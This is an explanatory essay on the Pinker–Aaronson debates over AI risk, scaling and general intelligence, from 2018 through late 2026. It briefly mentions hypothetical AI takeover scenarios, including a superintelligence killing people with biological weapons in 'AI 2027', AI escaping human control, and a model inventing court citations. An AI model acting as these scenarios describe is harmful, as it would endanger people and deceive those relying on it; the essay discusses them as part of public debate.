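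Two readers doubted that statistical learning could ever produce reasoning. One of them, mjgeddes, who hoped to write a superintelligence in the programming language Haskell, thought that probabilistic methods suited perception but that common sense and natural language would need formal logic. The prediction about language was badly wrong, since language is now one of the things statistical models do best.

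Jon K. had a more precise worry about gradient descent, the method that trains a neural network through many small adjustments, each in the direction that reduces its error. The method does struggle to learn the parity function, which tells whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. Changing any digit changes the answer, so on random strings a network that takes account of every digit but one does no better than chance, and its errors give almost no indication of which way to adjust it. A language model can avoid this problem by writing a one-line program that counts the ones.

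### Chace, Torres and Pinker's reply

Critics elsewhere found factual errors that nobody in the thread had mentioned. Calum Chace, who writes books about AI, reviewed *Enlightenment Now* on his blog and called its treatment of AI risk a "blind spot". Pinker had written that, as far as he knew, there were no projects to build an AGI. Chace named three, including DeepMind, the London company that set out to "solve intelligence". Pinker had also described AGI as omniscient and omnipotent, and Chace suspected he was confusing it with superintelligence. Finally, Pinker had listed Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who was one of the first to warn about AI risk, among the experts who doubted the danger.

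Chace's criticism held up less well when he called it "bizarre" of Pinker to say that driving a car is an easier engineering problem than unloading a dishwasher. Robot taxis were carrying paying passengers in several cities before robots could reliably do the dishes in an ordinary kitchen. Like Aaronson, Chace still highly recommended the book.

Torres (2019), in *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment*, published in Salon, was much angrier. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, had written to Russell, who agreed that Pinker had misrepresented him. Torres also counted at least 45 AGI projects, including one at Harvard, Pinker's university. These projects don't prove that general intelligence is a coherent idea, since alchemists had projects too. But they do show that Pinker hadn't looked, and his advice, "Don't build one", isn't reassuring when people are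 already trying to.

Torres also objected to Pinker's division of the debate into optimists and pessimists, because many who worry most about extinction expect a marvellous future if humanity survives, and they worry because there is so much to lose. In a longer paper, *A detailed critique of one section of Steven Pinker's chapter*, Torres complained that Pinker ignored the scholarly literature and often relied on magazine and newspaper articles instead.

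Pinker replied in an email that the biologist Jerry Coyne published on his blog, Why Evolution Is True. He called the AI threat "completely hypothetical" and said that most AI researchers dismissed it. Chace had called a similar claim grossly misleading, because many researchers doubted that superintelligence was near but very few denied that it was a serious possibility within a century or two. Pinker didn't mention the AGI projects, but he defended his use of Russell. In the article Pinker had cited, Russell wrote that there were "reasons for optimism" and listed five ways in which people would manage the risks. Pinker accused people who spread fear of AI of imagining a technology without safeguards and then announcing that it needs them. He wrote that even his food processor had a safety guard, and that nobody would build a machine whose only goal was to make paper clips.

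The defence of listing Russell as a sceptic about AI risk fails by Pinker's own standards. Russell was conditionally optimistic about AI, as Pinker is about climate change, and nobody would list a climate scientist as a sceptic about global warming for saying that carbon pricing could help. The point about safeguards is better, because engineers do normally add them. But a food processor's guard works because its designers know exactly where the blade is, and Russell and others worry that nobody yet knows how to build the equivalent for a machine cleverer than its designers.

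Häggström (2019), in *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk*, came to distrust Pinker much as Yudkowsky had, after loving *How the Mind Works* and *The Blank Slate*. He observed that the chapter's misleading claims all supported ignoring existential risk. If so, the cause was probably bias, since carelessness would also have produced some errors that made AI look more dangerous. But bias isn't dishonesty, and critics already angry about the chapter were unlikely to look for errors that favoured their own side.

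A reader discussing *Critique of existential threats chapter in Enlightenment Now* on the Effective Altruism Forum called the chapter "an extremely bad interlude in an otherwise excellent book". The reader wanted somebody to send Pinker a short, temperate list of experts who disagreed with him, beginning with Russell. Pinker and Russell later appeared on a Future of Life Institute podcast, where they spent more than forty minutes discussing whether superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence.

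## How did the 2018 disagreement return in the 2022 exchange on scaling?

In 2018 Pinker and Aaronson were arguing about machines that nobody had built. By 2022 they could argue about GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2020. A language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, and GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. It could also translate, write verse and produce simple computer programs, though nobody had programmed it for these tasks. Scaling means building the same kind of model with more parameters, text and computing power, and people disagreed about how capable that would make the models.

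The dispute grew out of emails among Pinker, Aaronson, the psychologist Gary Marcus, the computer scientist Ernest Davis, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger. Marcus and Davis collected GPT-3's blunders, and Alexander predicted that bigger models would stop making them. Hofstadter was also struck by the blunders, but what such systems might become terrified him. Pinker wrote an essay and asked whether "either of the Scotts" would publish it. Aaronson did so in June 2022, with his own response and Pinker's reply, as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*

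Neither man mentions the 2018 review in these essays or in the follow-up that July, but much of the argument is the same. Pinker linked the two disputes in September 2026, when he listed his reasons for doubting that AI will destroy humanity. He wrote that his argument about the nature of intelligence had been "the focus of my later exchange" with Aaronson.

### As many intelligences as goals

In his essay, Pinker separates whether people use language as GPT-3 does from whether scaling leads to AGI. He thinks people don't use language that way. He estimates GPT-3's training text at half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children speak quite well after three years. Children also need people to talk with, since the hearing children of deaf parents don't learn to speak from radio and television. These are good reasons to reject GPT-3 as a theory of the human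 mind. But they have little bearing on whether scaling leads to AGI, because Pinker grants that a machine can outdo nature while working differently, as aeroplanes do.

Pinker thought that question was ill-conceived. In his book he had called the idea of AGI "barely coherent", and now he called general intelligence "meaningless". He defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". A basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose. A strategy that works under professional rules may also fail under college rules. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and that the future will bring only "better and better gadgets".

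A reader, Andrew Gauthier, replied that the same player can work out strategies for both sets of rules, and can also drive a car and look after a baby. Pinker had counted the strategies, but the dispute is about the system that produces them. Pinker's definition of intelligence also fits his opponents' view fairly well. New Savanna's *Just what is intelligence anyhow* (2022) quotes a post saying that it is almost word for word the definition John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, used decades earlier.

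Pinker also wrote that no logician had ever set out what general intelligence would consist of, but Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had proposed a formal measure more than ten years earlier. It adds up how well an agent would do in every environment a computer could simulate, weighting each by 2 to the power of −*K*, where *K* is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the idea Aaronson had explained to Pinker for the book. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits about a millionth, so simple environments dominate the score.

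Vanessa Kosoy, who works on this theory, mentioned the measure in the comments and listed its faults, including that it doesn't make clear how to account for limits on computing power. Nobody can calculate *K* in general, and its value depends on the programming language used, so changing the language could reverse the ranking of two agents of similar ability. The measure shows that general intelligence can be defined, but it's of little use for telling whether GPT-3 has general intelligence.

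### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence either, so he offered an example. Imagine an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. Give it the physics of 1904, and it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. (The real Einstein took about ten years to get from one to the other, and a thousandth of ten years is under four days.)

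In 2018 Aaronson had used Newton as his example and argued that physics probably allows much better brains than Newton's. The Einstein example assumes only that thinking is computation, as Pinker has long believed. A computer could then in principle simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron, and a faster computer could run the simulation faster. Anyone who denies this has to claim, as the physicist Roger Penrose does, that the brain uses some physics that no computer can simulate. Aaronson then added AI versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, each able to work with thousands of its own copies.

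Pinker replied that current AI was not heading towards simulated brains, and that in many areas "Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein thought that only a world government could save mankind, and Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear bombs unless it submitted to one. If both men had thought faster, they would have given the same advice sooner. These examples are a good reason not to confuse brilliance with wisdom, but a machine that transformed physics in a week would be formidable regardless of its political views.

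Pinker also argued that speed hardly helps when the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If a theory takes *n* bits to write down, a scientist trying every string of that length has 2 to the power of *n* strings to test. Each extra bit doubles that number, and ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, so working a thousand times faster adds only about ten bits. A scientist who had time to try every 40-bit theory could now try every 50-bit one, which doesn't help if the true theory needs 500.

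In the first comment under the essays, Aaronson called this a "switcheroo". The machine he imagines is already as good as Einstein at finding short cuts through the possible theories before he speeds it up. Aaronson is right, because Einstein did not try every string of symbols. Whatever method Einstein used took ten years, and the machine would cut that to days.

It's harder to say what the machine would do next. Aaronson allowed that Einstein might not have got much further in a thousand years than he did in his real lifetime, but considered this a radical view. Davis found it quite plausible. He imagined speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity and atoms, and expected the result to be thousands of mediocre papers. The real Einstein spent much of his last thirty years on a unified theory that failed, which gives Davis some support. Aaronson answered that he meant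 a whole community of great thinkers. Davis replied that if all of history ran a thousand times faster, things would happen a thousand times as fast, and "So what?" But in Aaronson's example, everyone else would still live at the old speed.

Pinker's best objection was that science depends on experiments. Faster thinking doesn't shorten clinical trials or particle accelerator experiments, so scientists who think a thousand times faster won't produce science a thousand times faster. If thinking takes nine-tenths of the time needed for a discovery and experiments take the rest, that speedup makes the discovery come less than ten times sooner. In 2018 he had used physical limits to argue that an AI could not quickly improve itself, and in 2022 he applied them to knowledge in general.

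This limit is tighter in some subjects than in others. A reader, Mateus Araújo, pointed out that the theories behind special relativity were in place by 1862, 43 years before Einstein published it. A faster thinker could have saved much of that time. But faster thinking can't always speed up the testing of a theory. Einstein finished general relativity in 1915, and astronomers had to wait for the solar eclipse of 1919 to confirm that the sun bends starlight as he had predicted.

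### From IQ to Superman

Aaronson's friend Sarah Constantin thought that Pinker's own views on IQ weakened his case. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single number called *g*. Pinker defends *g* as a measure of how people differ, and Constantin asked why it should stop making sense just beyond the cleverest person who has ever lived. In July, Aaronson published Pinker's answer to her in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022).

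Pinker compared *g* to a magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with more powerful engines often have better sound systems, but the rating doesn't explain how engines work, and nobody can build a supercar by extrapolating it. He added that if superintelligence means a very high IQ score, it has existed since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person.

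Four years later, Alexander (2026) returned to this subject in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He observes that the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best forecasts, often without special training in these skills. Pinker's car analogy can explain this. A luxury car maker spends more on every part, and an AI company that spends more on computing power and text improves many skills at once. But people who believe in scaling need only this broad improvement. If the same few ingredients keep improving almost everything, it hardly matters whether the result deserves to be called general intelligence.

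Pinker also likened superintelligence to Superman's powers and to perpetual motion. Anyone can define these things and would recognise them on sight, but that doesn't make them physically possible. Aaronson noticed that this was a big change, because he had understood Pinker to mean that nobody could recognise a superintelligence. The new claim is harder to defend. Perpetual motion would break the laws of thermodynamics, but Pinker named no law that forbids a mind as far above von Neumann's as von Neumann's was above the average. Aaronson repeated his 2018 point about the birth canal and added that evolution had not designed the brain for algebraic number theory. He asked whether Pinker thought such machines would take thousands of years, or that they might come this century and still be mere tools.

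### Forecasts and results

Y2K came up again, but this time Aaronson mentioned it, as a case where the people who dismissed the alarm were right. He described two ways of reacting to something new that is growing fast. In "February 2020 mode", serious people explain why the virus can't possibly take over the world. In "March 2020 mode", they ask why nobody prepared. The first is often wiser, but only a month separates them. Aaronson placed himself at about 26 February. Pinker objected, correctly, that a growing number of infections is a poor analogy for growing intelligence, but Aaronson's point was how quickly reasonable people can change their minds.

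Pinker doubted that bigger models would avoid the blunders that Marcus and Davis had found. He also wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show how well it could fake one. He thought this was because GPT-3 merely extrapolates text and can't represent what anybody intends to say. His remark about how people used it was soon out of date. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a descendant of GPT-3, five months later, and in 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers who had used ChatGPT for a real brief and cited court cases it had invented.

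One of the blunders was on a question about how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander says that GPT-4 answered it correctly, and that an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. He also quotes Pinker doubting in 2023 that AI would "improve exponentially", at a time when models couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon. Pinker has clearly lost this part of the argument. However, he had written in 2022 that eliminating the blunders would not mean a model was approaching AGI, "whatever that is". Solved problems can't refute that claim, because he thinks the term has no meaning.

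Aaronson expected to know much more by 2030, including whether language models could produce original mathematical proofs. The Navier-Stokes result answered that question early. In the comments, Aaronson had written that the future would belong more to AIs than to people once AIs could design new fusion reactors from a vague description, write literary masterpieces by the thousand and prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The computer scientist Boaz Barak doubted that even superhuman proofs would change how people see themselves, since most people have never heard of Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians.

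Scaling alone did not produce these results. Barak had warned that a model 100 times bigger would cost 10,000 times as much to train, and Aaronson thought GPT-3 had already used up much of the text on the internet. He guessed that original insights would need new training methods, perhaps like that of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Developers have since done something similar by letting models practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, so the results don't show how much a bigger GPT-3 could have done through scaling alone.

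A model that is good at mathematics also may not be equally good at research that depends on experiments. It can practise on many proofs because a computer can check each one quickly, but a laboratory experiment may take months. Pinker would expect this sort of unevenness.

A reader reminded Aaronson of a 2009 interview in which he had thought self-improving AI was probably a few thousand years away. Aaronson replied that he had "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution". (Deep learning uses large neural networks, such as GPT-3.) He had once thought that the idea of human-level AI simply emerging when computers became powerful enough was one of the stupidest he had ever heard. He now thought it contained more truth than almost anyone had imagined in 2000. He also used to tell people that computing power wasn't "magical pixie dust", and had used almost the same phrase in the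 2018 review to sum up Pinker's view of intelligence.

According to Aaronson, Yudkowsky hadn't foreseen the success of scaling either. That success had moved Yudkowsky from worry to despair, and had led Aaronson, who once thought that not everyone needed to worry about AI, to think that everyone should. In 2018 Aaronson had ranked AI below other dangers because he thought it was further off, so it was reasonable for him to rank it higher now.

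### The dangers they see

Aaronson acted on this by leaving quantum computing for a year to work on the theory of AI safety at OpenAI. He said in the comments that GPT-3 and similar systems had finally given researchers something to experiment on, and that he could now see how the misuse of today's AI connected to civilisation's long-term future. Pinker suspected that such theory would help little. The dangers he took seriously were mass unemployment and systems that sort people unfairly or deceive them. He expected each danger to need its own policies and patches, as falls, fires and drownings do.

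Aaronson first repeated that a machine needn't want to dominate anyone to be dangerous. People have wiped out at least 900 animal species, he noted, mostly because the animals were in the way or nobody cared enough to protect them. He then supposed that Pinker was right and every AI would have a narrow goal, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis or writing "a popular book about cognitive science, filled with pop-culture references and humor". If machines beat the best people at every such task, he argued, humanity would be living in "a giant AI-run preschool or retirement home". This second argument is stronger than those of 2018 in one respect, because it accepts Pinker's premise of narrow AIs and doesn't depend on general intelligence. But it concludes that people would lose purpose and control, and a further argument would be needed to show that they would go extinct.

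When Araújo proposed banning AI research, Aaronson replied that civilisation was heading for a very dark time even without AI, because of climate change, pandemics and autocrats with nuclear weapons. He added that enforcing a ban would require horrific surveillance. By comparison, he thought, a future under benevolent machines began to look quite good. In 2018 he had cited much the same dangers as reasons to worry less about AI, but now he used them as reasons to take a chance on it. The new argument works only if AI is more likely to relieve those dangers than to add to them, which he didn't argue. Araújo answered that governments could control the few factories that make advanced chips, as they control the supply of uranium.

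Pinker's view of existential risk has changed much less. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him as saying that discussions of it are "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, psychology and "real AI". In September 2026 Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) because he thinks debates reward showmanship. He stood by his claim that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous, including the one in which a machine turns people into paper clips.

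Pinker's longest recent statement is *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, published on 23 November 2026. It opens with *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote, in which a superintelligence kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Pinker points out that 2027 is weeks away and was the forecasters' most likely year when they published, though he adds that their median estimates were later. But in the passage he quotes, the killing happens in mid-2030, so the start of 2027 won't show whether the forecast was wrong.

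Five days earlier, Pinker had signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI that the company itself warns could "escape human control". Hofstadter, Marcus and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, also signed. Pinker could sign without retracting anything he had told Aaronson, because someone who doesn't believe the warning can still object to a company that issues it and keeps building the technology.
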